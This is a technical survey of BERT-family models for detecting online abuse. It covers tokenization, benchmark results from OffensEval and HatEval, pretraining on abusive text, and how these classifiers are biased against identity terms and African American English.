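BERT and RoBERTa accept at most 512 pieces, and users often set a lower limit to save computing time. They usually discard any text beyond the limit. This is harmless for most tweets but risky for long comments because, as Howard and Ruder point out, the evidence for a text's class is often in a few words that can occur anywhere. For example, the classifier would miss an insult that follows 600 polite words.

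Text full of links and unusual words reaches the model's input limit sooner, because the tokenizer splits each link or unusual word into several pieces. One remedy is to score overlapping sections of a long comment separately and keep the highest score. This catches insults near the end of the comment, but it also gives a long comment more chances to be wrongly flagged.

### Slang and misspellings

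BERT splits words into pieces, so it always has some input for a new word, unlike the GRUs that gave every unknown spelling the same vector. But the pieces can have little to do with the word's meaning. *Noisy Text Data* (2020) shows BERT splitting "natuee", a misspelling of "nature", into *nat*, *ue* and *e*. Unlike a character n-gram model or fastText, BERT uses only one split of each word, so one wrong letter can change every piece.

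*Adv-BERT* (2020) reports that a single typo in a randomly chosen word lowered BERT's accuracy on SST-2 from 92.9% to 86.1%, and a typo in the word with the most influence on the model lowered it to 69.0%. With eight or more typos in random words, accuracy fell below 50%. Random noise would not lower a two-way classifier's accuracy that far, so the typos themselves were presumably chosen to mislead the model. Accidental typos probably do less damage, which makes the result more relevant to deliberate filter evasion than to hurried typing.

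Splitting words into pieces seems to help overall on real comments. *Neural Word Decomposition Models for Abusive Language Detection* tests the splitting separately from the rest of BERT. A simple classifier that averages word vectors had a weighted F1 of 93.3 at detecting attacks in Wikipedia comments. When the researchers first split the text with BERT's program, F1 rose to 94.5, halfway to the full BERT model's 95.7. When they instead used pieces learned only from the training comments, F1 fell to 81.5, and they conclude that the pieces have to come from a large body of text. But labelling every comment harmless would score about 81.5, so something else may have gone wrong in that run.

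RoBERTa's byte-based vocabulary can represent any symbol or emoji, though a misspelling still breaks into unfamiliar pieces. Aguilar, McCann and colleagues (2020) note in *Char2Subword* that character-level models cope well with misspellings, but that their inputs become very long and meaningful words become harder to learn. If the input is five times as long, self-attention has 25 times as many pairs to compute. As a compromise, the researchers keep BERT's pieces but compute each piece's vector from its characters.

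### ModernBERT

Many systems kept using the original BERT for several years. In *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer*, Warner, Chaffin and colleagues (2024) updated the design with methods from large generative models and called the result ModernBERT. The base version has 22 layers and 149 million parameters, and the large version has 28 layers and 395 million parameters.

ModernBERT raises the length limit from 512 pieces to 8,192. Full attention over 8,192 pieces requires 67 million pairs per head, so only every third layer uses it. In the other layers, each piece attends only to pieces within a window of 128, which cuts the number of pairs to about a million. ModernBERT also drops the learned position vectors and instead rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on position, so that their product reflects how far apart two pieces are.

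Warner and colleagues trained ModernBERT on 2 trillion tokens of mostly English text, including scientific papers and program code, with a new vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. RoBERTa processed roughly as many tokens in training, but by going over a much smaller collection many times. ModernBERT's training hides 30% of the tokens instead of the original 15%, which later research had found too low, and drops the next-sentence task.

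On GLUE, a collection of language tasks that includes MNLI and SST-2 but none involving abuse, the base version averages 88.4, compared with 86.4 for RoBERTa-base and 84.7 for BERT-base.

Whether ModernBERT-base is faster than BERT-base depends on how much the texts vary in length. When every text fills all 512 tokens, ModernBERT processes 148,000 tokens per second on one consumer graphics card and BERT processes 180,000. When lengths vary around an average of 256, ModernBERT processes 147,000 and BERT 90,000, because half of BERT's computation goes to padding, the filler that makes all texts in a batch equally long, which ModernBERT removes. Comments vary widely in length, so the second comparison is more relevant to moderation, although a site running BERT could recover part of the loss by grouping comments of similar length.

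## What BERT and RoBERTa gained over earlier models, 2019 to 2021

BERT and RoBERTa made large gains on general language tasks, but their gains in detecting abuse were smaller and varied between datasets. The clearest evidence comes from competitions, where all teams receive the same training set and every entry is scored on the same hidden test set, although some teams add other training data. BERT models took most of the top places in OffensEval 2019, but a typical BERT model did only about as well as a good convolutional network. A support vector machine won HatEval, which was held alongside OffensEval, and fine-tuned BERT scored far below the winner.

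### OffensEval 2019

OffensEval was part of SemEval, a yearly series of competitions on language tasks. In the main task, teams had to classify tweets from the OLID dataset as offensive or not. The training set had 13,240 tweets and the test set had 860, of which 240 were offensive. Zampieri, Malmasi and colleagues (2019) ranked the 104 entries by macro-F1 in *SemEval-2019 Task 6* and added three models of their own for comparison.

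| System | Macro-F1 |
| --- | --- |
| Every tweet labelled inoffensive | 0.420 |
| Support vector machine (organizers) | 0.690 |
| Bidirectional LSTM (organizers) | 0.750 |
| CNN (organizers) | 0.800 |
| Best entry without BERT | 0.806 |
| Second place | 0.815 |
| Winner, BERT-base | 0.829 |

The winning team at SemEval-2019 Task 6 fine-tuned BERT-base for two epochs with nearly default settings, truncating tweets to 64 tokens. Seven of the top ten teams used BERT, including Zhu, Tian and Kübler, who placed third (*UM-IU@LING at SemEval-2019 Task 6*, 2019). The best entry without BERT combined a CNN with recurrent networks and used word vectors trained on tweets. The organizers' own CNN would have placed tenth.

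BERT's advantage over a simple recurrent network was mostly in recall. The LSTM in *USF at SemEval-2019 Task 6* (Goel and Sharma, 2019) had a macro-F1 of 0.738. It detected 120 of the 240 offensive tweets and wrongly flagged 41 others. The winning BERT model had an F1 of 0.752 on the offensive class, according to *HateBERT* (Caselli, Basile and colleagues, 2021). This score and its macro-F1 imply that it detected about 178 offensive tweets and wrongly flagged about 55 others. The LSTM was a weak example of its kind because it kept only the 1,000 most common words, which excluded rare insults and most misspellings.

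The winning score is also a poor guide to what BERT usually achieves, since it was the best of many BERT entries. Caselli and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base five times on the same data and got an average score of 0.803, with a standard deviation of 0.006. That is five points above the organizers' LSTM and level with their CNN. The winner scored 0.026 above BERT-base's average, which is too much for a lucky seed alone to explain, so its text cleaning or settings probably helped. Luck with the test set may have helped too, since the set has only 240 offensive tweets and a score near 0.83 would typically shift by roughly 0.015 (its standard error) on a different sample of the same size.

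Pretraining also helped recurrent networks. Wiedemann, Yimam and Biemann (2020), in *UHH-LT at SemEval-2020 Task 12*, describe their 2019 entry as a recurrent network that they had first trained to predict topic clusters. It came 14th, with a score between 0.782 and 0.789. That is more than halfway from the score of the organizers' LSTM to that of a typical BERT, though the two recurrent systems probably differed in other ways as well.

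BERT's results were mixed in the two smaller tasks. A BERT system scored highest (0.660) at identifying the target of an insult. But a team that had come 76th in the main task used a list of keywords to win the task of separating targeted insults from general swearing, scoring 0.755. Only 27 of the test tweets in that task were untargeted, so classifying a few tweets differently could have changed the ranking.

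### HatEval and the support vector machine that won

HatEval covered a narrower task, detecting hate speech against immigrants or women in English and Spanish. Basile, Bosco and colleagues (2019), in *SemEval-2019 Task 5*, count 74 participating teams. The best English system scored a macro-F1 of 0.651. Sarkar, Zampieri and colleagues (2021), in *fBERT*, describe it as a support vector machine that took its input from Google's Universal Sentence Encoder, a pretrained network that turns a sentence into a vector. The winning team therefore used pretraining but did not need to fine-tune a transformer.

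*KDEHatEval at SemEval-2019 Task 5* (Siddiqua, Chy and Aono, 2019) lists the accuracy and average recall of several systems on the 2,971 English test tweets, 42% of which are hateful. These figures are enough to calculate how many hateful and non-hateful tweets each system flagged. The two F1 scores that Caselli and colleagues report for BERT allow the same calculation.

| System | Hateful tweets flagged | Harmless tweets flagged | Macro-F1 |
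| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear support vector machine (organizers) | 91% | 81% | 0.451 |
| BERT-base, average of five runs | 97% | 80% | 0.480 |
| Winner | 84% | 49% | 0.651 |

BERT flagged almost every tweet. A higher threshold would have lowered both the share of hateful tweets it found and its false-alarm rate, and BERT and the winner could lie on the same ROC curve. If they do, BERT ranked the tweets about as well as the winner and lost mainly because its threshold was wrong for this test set. Comparing the two systems' AUCs would show whether this is true. The organizers' linear baseline was worse than BERT by any reasonable threshold-free standard, since it raised about as many false alarms and found fewer of the hateful tweets.

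Teams had little warning of this. *LT3 at SemEval-2019 Task 5* reports good results on the training data but a considerable drop in recall on the test set. If this means recall averaged over both classes, it would also fall when a system flags too many harmless tweets. *ltl.uni-due at SemEval 2019 Task 5* compares simple and deep models on the English data and selects a support vector machine, which came 23rd of 69.

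A change in the share of hateful tweets can't explain the drop, because that share was about 42% in both the training and the test set. The content must have differed, so that harmless test tweets resembled hateful training tweets. Later results support this. Caselli and colleagues found that BERT scored 0.611 on the HatEval test set after training on a relabelled version of OLID, but 0.480 after training on HatEval's own tweets. *From Specialization to Generalization* (Edman, Dementieva and Fraser, 2026) reports that a four-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned on the HatEval training set scored 0.557, while GPT5-mini scored 0.668 with prompting alone. Models seem to have learned patterns from the training tweets that did not hold for the test set, and a development set similar to the training data would have hidden the problem.

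Using BERT without fine-tuning did not help either. Siddiqua and colleagues combined a CNN and a recurrent network with fixed vectors from BERT-large and two other pretrained encoders, and scored 0.440, compared with 0.443 without the vectors. The winning team's approach did not generalize well. That team also used sentence embeddings in OffensEval, where Zampieri and colleagues ranked it 87th.

### OffensEval 2020 and its easy test set

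The next OffensEval added Arabic, Danish, Greek and Turkish. For English, the organizers provided SOLID, a collection of about nine million tweets labelled automatically by models trained on OLID. Zampieri, Nakov and colleagues (2020) report in *SemEval-2020 Task 12* that the winning macro-F1 for English was 0.920, compared with 0.829 the year before, and suggest that the larger training set helped.

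Wiedemann and colleagues, who won OffensEval 2020, did not use the 2020 training labels. Models trained on OLID, the 2019 dataset, had produced those labels, so the team reasoned that they could add no information beyond OLID itself and fine-tuned only on OLID. BERT-base trained this way scored 0.910 on the new test set, whereas similar models had scored about 0.80 on the old one. The model and the labelled data had barely changed, so the new test set must have been much easier.

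Its construction explains why. The organizers used their models to pick out probably offensive tweets, and people then checked these by hand. They added 2,500 tweets that the models considered inoffensive, with no further check. The test set contains 2,807 inoffensive tweets, so the other 307 were presumably ones that the models had flagged and the annotators cleared. Under that assumption, a program that simply repeated the organizers' automatic labels would get every offensive tweet right, every one of the 2,500 right and all 307 wrong:

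- F1 on the offensive class = 2 × 1,090 / (2 × 1,090 + 307) = 0.877
- F1 on the inoffensive class = 2 × 2,500 / (2 × 2,500 + 307) = 0.942
- macro-F1 = 0.909

The median team in the English ranking scored 0.909. BERT-base missed only 2% of the offensive tweets but wrongly flagged about 275 others, which is consistent with most of the difficulty lying in those 307 tweets. Borderline tweets that the models had wrongly classified as harmless were either missing from the test set or mislabeled in it.

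The winning team scored 0.9204 and the runner-up 0.9198, and 59 of the more than 80 teams finished within two points of the top. The winners, Wiedemann and colleagues, continued RoBERTa-large's pretraining on 436,123 of the SOLID tweets, fine-tuned it ten times, each time on a different nine-tenths of OLID, and took a majority vote of the resulting models. Over ten runs, the extra pretraining raised the average score from 0.9193 to 0.9212, slightly above the submitted vote's 0.9204. The organizers' report credits the win to ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, but the team tested its ALBERT ensembles on these labels only after the competition.

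Their experiments also compare BERT with RoBERTa directly. RoBERTa-base scored 0.917 and BERT-base 0.910, a difference of about 24 tweets in nearly 3,900. RoBERTa-large scored 0.920 and BERT-large 0.916. These scores come from single runs on a test set with little room for improvement, so they are weak evidence of how far RoBERTa would be ahead on harder data.

For the other four languages people had labelled the test sets by hand, and the scores were mostly lower.

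| Language | Test texts | Offensive | Winner's model | Macro-F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arabic | 2,000 | 402 | BERT for Arabic | 0.902 |
| Greek | 1,544 | 425 | multilingual BERT | 0.852 |
| Turkish | 3,528 | 716 | multilingual RoBERTa | 0.826 |
| Danish | 329 | 41 | Nordic BERT | 0.812 |

The team Galileo placed in the top three in all five languages by fine-tuning a multilingual RoBERTa on all the data together. Data from the other languages could therefore help with a language that had little labelled data, and the shared model performed as well as one made for that language, or only slightly worse. The evidence for transformers was weakest in Danish, where a team using no neural network came sixth with 0.774. The Danish test set had only 41 offensive comments, so each one missed lowers recall by 2.4 points, and the gap of 0.038 to the winner is not firm evidence that the winning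 system was better.

### BERT on the older tweet datasets

Mozafari, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2019), in *A BERT-Based Transfer Learning Approach for Hate Speech Detection*, tested four ways of building a classifier on BERT-base. The first was ordinary fine-tuning with a linear layer, and the second added two hidden layers before the linear one. The third passed the final vectors of all the word pieces to a bidirectional LSTM, and the fourth ran a CNN over the output of all twelve layers. They used the tweet dataset of Davidson and colleagues and a set of 19,697 tweets that combined Waseem and Hovy's dataset with a later one by Waseem, and reported weighted F1 in per cent.

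| Classifier | Waseem, merged | Davidson |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best earlier result they cite | 80 | 90 |
| BERT, linear layer | 81 | 91 |
| BERT, two hidden layers | 76 | 77 |
| BERT, LSTM | 86 | 92 |
| BERT, CNN over all layers | 88 | 92 |

Standard fine-tuning gained one point on each dataset. Adding the CNN gained seven more on the Waseem tweets and one more on Davidson's. But the earlier results come from other papers, which used different splits and some different tweets. A fairer figure for the older methods on Waseem and Hovy's data is the 83.8 that Mishra and colleagues got with character n-grams, which is higher than plain BERT's 81. The split was also random by tweet, so the few people who wrote most of the hateful tweets could appear in both the training and test sets.

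The weighted average again hides poor results on hate speech, the class that matters most. The best model labelled 63% of the hate speech in Davidson's dataset as merely offensive, so its recall on that class was at most 0.37, compared with 0.61 for the 2017 logistic regression. Mozafari and colleagues argue that many of these tweets only use slurs in everyday speech and that annotators mislabelled them as hateful. That may be true of some, but one could use the same argument to excuse any other classifier's errors.

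They report only one run per design, a serious gap. *Probing Critical Learning Dynamics of PLMs for Hate Speech Detection* (2024) reports BERT scores on Waseem's tweets ranging from 0.786 to 0.840 across runs that differ in random seed and other settings. On Davidson's tweets, most of its successful runs score about 0.92, but several runs score exactly 0.454. If hate speech and offensive language count as one class, 0.454 is the macro-F1 of a program that labels every tweet abusive. The models in those runs had not learned to tell the classes apart. The drop to 77 with two hidden layers might likewise be due more to a bad run than to the design.

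### Pretraining on abuse

BERT was trained on books and Wikipedia, so an obvious way to improve it for detecting abuse is to train it further on the language that abusive people use. Caselli and colleagues collected 1,492,740 comments, about 44 million tokens, from communities that Reddit had banned for abusive or hateful content. They created HateBERT by further training BERT-base to predict hidden words in almost all of these comments, making 100 passes in 18 days on one graphics processor.

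HateBERT's predictions differed clearly from BERT's. For "Women are ___", BERT's top predictions were "excluded", "encouraged" and "included", while HateBERT's were three insults about intelligence. Explicitly offensive words make up only 1.2% of the comments, so the training data included a good deal of hostile text without them.

To measure the benefit, both models were fine-tuned five times on each of three datasets. One of the three, AbusEval, uses the OLID tweets with stricter labels, which don't count swearing as abuse unless it is aimed at someone.

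| Test set | BERT-base | HateBERT | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OffensEval 2019 | 0.803 ± 0.006 | 0.809 ± 0.008 | 0.006 |
| AbusEval | 0.727 ± 0.008 | 0.765 ± 0.006 | 0.038 |
| HatEval | 0.480 ± 0.008 | 0.516 ± 0.007 | 0.036 |

The gain on OffensEval is within the variation between runs. The gains on AbusEval and HatEval are four to six times the standard deviation, so different seeds can't explain them. However, the AbusEval test set has only 178 abusive tweets, and another sample might show a noticeably smaller or larger gain. On HatEval, HateBERT still flagged about 75% of the harmless tweets, compared with 80% for BERT. A plausible reason for the smaller gain on OffensEval is that many offensive tweets contain swear words, which BERT can learn from 13,000 examples, while abuse in the narrower sense depends more on phrasing. A disproportionate share of the pretraining comments came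 from one community devoted to mocking fat people, which Caselli and colleagues acknowledge as a bias.

Sarkar and colleagues did much the same with tweets. Their model, fBERT, is BERT-base trained further on 1.4 million SOLID tweets that were automatically rated as probably offensive. It scored 0.813 on OLID, 0.596 on HatEval and 0.878 on Davidson's tweets, where BERT-base scored 0.794, 0.483 and 0.806. They report no repeated runs, and they chose the cut-off for "probably offensive" by comparing scores on the test sets, which favours fBERT a little. The strictest cut-off gave 0.801, 0.554 and 0.865, still well above BERT-base on the last two. Text from the same platform as the test data may be more useful than Reddit comments, although the two models also differ in how long they were trained.

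Further pretraining can also use ordinary tweets. TweetEval (2020), a collection of tweet classification tasks, came with a version of RoBERTa-base further pretrained on Twitter text. In *ur-iw-hnt at GermEval 2021*, Tran and Kruschwitz (2021) used a similar model, BERTweet, to detect toxic German Facebook comments after machine-translating them into English. It scored 0.683, compared with 0.633 for BERT-base on the same translations and 0.661 for the best German model on the original comments. They ran each model once, on 944 test comments. Another of their ten models labelled every comment harmless, the same kind of failure as the runs that scored 0.454 on Davidson's tweets.

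### Which gains exceed the noise

The table compares BERT-type models with earlier models that were scored on the same or nearly the same data. It omits OffensEval 2020 because the organizers published no recurrent or n-gram baseline for English.

| Dataset | Earlier model | BERT-type model | Difference | Larger than noise? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLID | LSTM, 0.750 | BERT-base, average of five, 0.803 | +0.053 | yes |
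| OLID | CNN, 0.800 | BERT-base, average of five, 0.803 | +0.003 | no |
| OLID | best entry without BERT, 0.806 | winning BERT, 0.829 | +0.023 | doubtful |
| HatEval | winner, 0.651 | BERT-base, average of five, 0.480 | −0.171 | yes |
| HatEval | winner, 0.651 | fBERT, 0.596 | −0.055 | probably |
| Waseem, merged (weighted F1) | multi-task network, 0.80 | BERT with CNN, 0.88 | +0.08 | unknown |
| Davidson (weighted F1) | logistic regression, 0.90 | BERT with CNN, 0.92 | +0.02 | unknown |

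Scores from repeated runs of BERT-base on OLID and HatEval have a standard deviation of 0.006 to 0.008, so two runs of the same model can easily differ by 0.01 and occasionally by 0.02. The choice of test tweets adds a standard error of about 0.015 to each OLID score, although two models tested on the same tweets share part of that error. BERT's advantage over the LSTM is clearly larger than both sources of variation combined. The winner's lead over the best entry without BERT is about one and a half standard errors, without adjusting for its selection as the best of 104.

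On the Waseem tweets, BERT's gain depends at least as much on the choice of baseline as on noise. The gain is 0.08 over the multi-task network but would be about 0.04 over Mishra and colleagues' n-gram classifier, and the spread between BERT runs on those tweets is slightly larger than 0.04.

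## Bias against identity terms and dialects

F1 and AUC summarise performance over a whole test set, so a classifier can score well while making far more mistakes on text by or about some groups than others. Researchers have mostly studied two such patterns. Classifiers give harmless comments high toxicity scores because they mention a group, such as gay people or Muslims, and they flag tweets in African American English as toxic much more often than tweets in the English that most white Americans write. Much of this bias comes from the training data, and moving from n-grams to recurrent networks and then to BERT did not remove either problem.

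### How a group's name becomes evidence of toxicity

Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, examined the Wikipedia comments on which Jigsaw trained its early toxicity models. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but in only 0.5% of all comments. About 9.6% of the comments were toxic, so by Bayes' rule

P(toxic | "gay") = 0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 ≈ 0.58

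A comment containing "gay" was therefore about six times as likely to be toxic as the average comment. By the same calculation, about 38% of comments containing "homosexual" were toxic, as were 19% of those containing "muslim" and 9% of those containing "atheist". Training pushes a model to use any feature that predicts the label, so the model learns to give higher scores to comments containing "gay". In a sentence with no other strong evidence, such as "I am a gay man", that word can be enough to push the score over the threshold.

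A neural network could learn that "gay" indicates toxicity only alongside hostile language, but to do so it needs harmless examples that contain the word. These percentages imply that only about 270 of the 127,820 training comments were harmless and contained "gay".

An ordinary test set does not reveal this bias because it has the same imbalance as the training data, as *Finding Good Representations of Emotions for Text Classification* points out. Researchers therefore write test sentences that differ only in the group they name. In *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, Garg, Limtiaco and colleagues (2019) give the example of a classifier that rated "Some people are gay" toxic and "Some people are straight" non-toxic. Their measure, counterfactual token fairness, is based on the difference |f(x) − f(x′)|, where x′ is the text x with one group's name replaced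 by another's. The measure works best on neutral sentences, since a stereotype about one group may be meaningless when applied to another.

Gender words cause similar errors. In *Reducing Gender Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, Park, Shin and Fung (2018) found that a model trained on an existing dataset classified "You are a good woman" as sexist. To reduce this bias, they adjusted word embeddings to remove gender associations, added training sentences with the gender words swapped, and trained on a larger corpus before fine-tuning. They report that these methods can cut gender bias by 90 to 98%, measured on template sentences, which are simpler than real comments.

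### Adding harmless examples

Dixon and colleagues built a test set of 77,000 sentences by inserting identity terms into templates. Half the sentences were harmless, such as "I am a ___ person, ask me anything", and half were toxic, such as "I hate all ___". To correct the imbalance in the training data, they added enough harmless text for each over-represented term to bring its toxic share down to the average for comments of similar length. This took 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles, which they assumed to be harmless. They checked 1,000 such passages by hand and found that 99.5% were harmless.

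They trained the same convolutional network ten times on the original data, ten times with the added passages, and ten times with 4,620 randomly chosen passages as a control.

| Training data | AUC, Wikipedia comments | AUC, template sentences | False-positive equality difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.960 | 0.952 | 74.1 |
| With random passages | 0.957 | 0.946 | 77.7 |
| With chosen passages | 0.959 | 0.960 | 52.9 |

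The last column measures how much the false-positive rate varies between identity terms:

Σ<sub>t</sub> |FPR − FPR<sub>t</sub>|

where FPR is the rate over all templates and FPR<sub>t</sub> the rate for sentences with term *t*. With 51 terms, the sum can't exceed 51, so the published figures presumably add up all ten training runs. If so, the average term's false-positive rate was about 15 points away from the overall rate before the correction and about 10 points away after it. The remedy cost 0.001 in AUC on ordinary comments and removed a little under a third of the variation. It did not make the model miss more attacks on particular groups, since the same measure for false negatives also fell, from 36.7 to 30.7.

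*Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity* (2020) gets comparable results without extra text by weighting the training examples. In the simplest such scheme, an example's weight is the overall frequency of its label divided by the frequency of that label among comments with the same identity term. With the figures above, a harmless comment containing "gay" would have a weight of 2.1 and a toxic one 0.17, so the word alone would no longer help predict the label.

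Dixon and colleagues distinguish a biased model from an unfair use of it. Suppose a model gives comments containing "gay" toxicity scores that are too high. If a site deletes every comment above a threshold, the model makes it harder to discuss gay people there. But if moderators read all comments before publication, starting with the highest scores, harmless comments containing "gay" appear sooner than other harmless comments, which puts people who did not use the word at a disadvantage.

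### Measuring bias without a threshold

The false-positive comparison depends on the chosen threshold. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, proposed measures based on AUC instead. They divide the test comments into those that mention a group (the subgroup) and all others (the background), and calculate AUC on three selections:

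- *Subgroup AUC* compares toxic and harmless comments that both mention the group.
- *BPSN AUC* (background positive, subgroup negative) compares toxic comments from the background with harmless ones that mention the group. A low value means many false positives for the group.
- *BNSP AUC* (background negative, subgroup positive) compares harmless comments from the background with toxic ones that mention the group. A low value means that the model misses attacks on the group.

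Suppose that a model gives eight comments these scores:

| | Harmless | Toxic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mention the group | 0.4, 0.7 | 0.85, 0.95 |
| All others | 0.1, 0.3 | 0.6, 0.8 |

Within each row, every toxic comment scores higher than every harmless one, so the subgroup AUC is 1. The BNSP AUC is also 1. The BPSN AUC compares toxic scores of 0.6 and 0.8 with harmless scores of 0.4 and 0.7. One of the four pairs is in the wrong order, which gives 0.75. The AUC over all eight comments is 15/16, or 0.94, so the problem barely shows in the overall figure. No single threshold separates all the toxic comments from all the harmless ones, because any threshold low enough to catch the toxic comment at 0.6 also flags the harmless one at 0.7.

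Borkan and colleagues applied the measures to two versions of the classifier behind Perspective, Jigsaw's public toxicity-scoring service. Jigsaw had trained the later version with Dixon and colleagues' remedy. On the template sentences, the results for the worst-affected terms were:

| Term | Subgroup AUC, first version | BPSN AUC, first version | BPSN AUC, later version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
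| homosexual | 0.98 | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| gay | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| lesbian | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| transgender | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.99 |

The first version separated friendly sentences about homosexual people from toxic ones almost perfectly. But more than half the time, it gave a friendly sentence containing "homosexual" a higher toxicity score than a toxic sentence about someone else.

The remedy reduced the shift but did not eliminate it. A fourth measure, the negative average equality gap, compares harmless comments about the group with other harmless comments. It is 0 if neither kind tends to score higher and 0.5 if the group's comments always do. For "gay", it fell only from 0.48 to 0.47, so a harmless sentence with the word still scored higher than other harmless sentences about 97% of the time. But the difference in score had shrunk enough that fewer of these sentences outscored toxic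 ones.

Bias was greater on real comments than on the templates, particularly for comments about Black, Jewish and gay people. On comments shorter than 100 characters, where Jigsaw had added most of the new text, the later version did better for most groups. It did not improve on comments about Black or Asian people, for whom Jigsaw had added no text. Across comments of all lengths, the two versions differed much less.

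### The 2019 Jigsaw competition

The real comments came from Civil Comments, a commenting platform used by about 50 news sites. The dataset has 1.8 million comments, each with a toxicity score equal to the share of annotators who called it toxic or very toxic. Annotators also labeled about 450,000 of the comments with the identity groups they mentioned. These labels cover indirect references, such as "same-sex marriage", that a list of terms could miss. Borkan and colleagues found that 8% of all comments were toxic, compared with 28% of those mentioning gay or lesbian people.

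Jigsaw used this dataset for a second Kaggle competition in 2019 and ranked entries by a score that combined accuracy and bias:

score = ¼ AUC + ¼ M(subgroup AUCs) + ¼ M(BPSN AUCs) + ¼ M(BNSP AUCs)

M is a kind of average over nine groups that gives extra weight to the lowest values:

M(m<sub>1</sub>, …, m<sub>9</sub>) = ((m<sub>1</sub><sup>−5</sup> + … + m<sub>9</sub><sup>−5</sup>) / 9)<sup>−1/5</sup>

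If eight groups have an AUC of 0.95 and one has 0.80, the ordinary average is 0.933 and M is 0.924, so M penalized poor performance on one group fairly mildly. The leading entries were ensembles of pretrained transformers, including BERT.

*Empirical Analysis of Multi-Task Learning for Reducing Identity Bias* (Vaidya, Mai and Ning, 2019) uses the same data to compare models without such pretraining. Its bias score is M computed over only the subgroup AUCs.

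| Model | Overall AUC | M(subgroup AUCs) | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression on words | 0.9488 | 0.8999 | 0.61 |
| CNN | 0.9635 | 0.9212 | 0.60 |
| Bidirectional GRU with attention | 0.9697 | 0.9325 | 0.66 |
| LSTM that also predicts identities | 0.9709 | 0.9407 | 0.71 |

Every model did worse on comments that mention a group than on comments in general, although the gap was smaller for the better models. The last model learns to predict which groups a comment mentions as well as whether it is toxic, which should help it distinguish mentioning a group from being toxic. Its training also gave triple weight to errors on harmless comments about a group. Vaidya and colleagues don't report results for the weighting alone, so either change could account for the gain. In this study, reducing bias did not reduce accuracy.

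### False alarms on African American English

Unlike bias against identity terms, which depends on whom a comment mentions, dialect bias affects the people who write the comments, whatever they write about. African American English (AAE) is a variety of English with its own grammar and vocabulary, used by many Black Americans and some other people. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from Perspective, which scored "I saw him yesterday" at 6% for toxicity and "I saw his ass yesterday", which means the same in AAE, at 95%.

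The classifiers were bidirectional LSTMs with attention, trained on the tweets that Davidson and colleagues labelled in 2017 and on about 100,000 tweets that Founta and colleagues labelled as hateful, abusive, spam or normal. A separate model estimated each tweet's dialect from its words. "White-aligned" tweets use words typical of areas with mostly white residents.

| Training data | Dialect of test tweets | Accuracy | False-positive rate, offensive or abusive | False-positive rate, harmless |
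| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Davidson | AAE | 94.3% | 46.3% | 1.1% |
| Davidson | White-aligned | 87.5% | 9.0% | 7.9% |
| Founta | AAE | 81.4% | 26.0% | 4.2% |
| Founta | White-aligned | 82.7% | 4.5% | 30.5% |

Of the AAE tweets that annotators had not labelled offensive, the classifier called 46.3% offensive. Yet it was more accurate on AAE tweets than on white-aligned tweets. It was wrong on only 5.7% of all AAE tweets, so annotators must have labelled at least 88% of them offensive (5.7 / 46.3 leaves at most 12% with any other label). The false-positive rate is therefore based on few tweets. Some of those were labelled "hate speech", and calling them offensive is a less serious error than flagging a harmless tweet.

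The bias also appeared in much larger collections. On 56 million tweets with no toxicity labels, the classifier trained on Davidson's data assigned an average probability of being offensive of 38.7% to AAE tweets and 18.5% to white-aligned tweets. On tweets by survey participants who stated their race, the averages were 20.0% for Black users and 13.5% for white users. This second comparison matters because it does not infer dialect from words, some of which may also trigger the classifier.

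Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, audited five datasets by training a logistic regression classifier on word n-grams from each. They applied the classifiers to tweets by users whose language was mostly black-aligned or white-aligned. The table shows the share of tweets assigned to each label for four of the datasets.

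| Training data | Label | Black-aligned | White-aligned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Davidson | hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Davidson | offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% |
| Founta | hateful | 11.1% | 6.1% |
| Founta | abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% |
| Golbeck | harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% |
| Waseem and Hovy | sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% |
| Waseem and Hovy | racism | 0.1% | 0.3% |

These are flagging rates rather than false-positive rates because nobody had labelled the tweets for abuse, so a real difference in how often the two groups write abusive tweets could in principle explain part of the gap. The audit's only exception, racism in the Waseem and Hovy data, involves very few tweets, and most of that dataset's racist examples are about Muslims.

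### Search terms, annotators and swear words

One explanation is how researchers collected the tweets. Davidson's 2017 dataset began with a search for terms from Hatebase, and the 2019 audit notes that some terms common in AAE returned many more tweets than others. The dataset contains a lot of AAE, but mostly in tweets with words from a hate lexicon. Sap and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since so few AAE tweets in their test data were labelled anything but offensive. A classifier trained on such data can learn to treat the dialect as a sign of offence, just as one trained on Wikipedia data learns to treat "gay" as a sign of toxicity. *Examining Racial Bias in an Online Abuse Corpus with Structural Topic Modeling* (2020) also finds that certain topics in the Founta data are disproportionately associated with AAE and disproportionately labelled abusive. That pattern could come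 from the sampling or the labelling.

Annotators may also misjudge AAE. To test this, Sap and colleagues showed crowd-workers 1,351 tweets either alone, with the tweet's likely dialect, or with the author's likely race. When workers saw only the tweet, they answered "yes" 42.5% of the time to whether an AAE tweet could offend anyone, compared with 33.1% when they also saw the dialect and 30.1% when they also saw the race. With "maybe" counted as half a "yes", the average fell from 0.55 to 0.44 in both cases. When workers were asked whether the tweet offended them personally, only seeing the race made a significant difference, lowering the average from 0.33 to 0.25.

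The experiment shows that labels depend on what annotators know about the author, but the effect of that knowledge alone may be smaller than measured. The instructions in both test conditions said that certain words are usually less toxic when minorities use them, which could have revealed the expected answer. Sap and colleagues also acknowledge that some annotators may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. They did not train a classifier on the new labels, so the effect on false positives is unknown.

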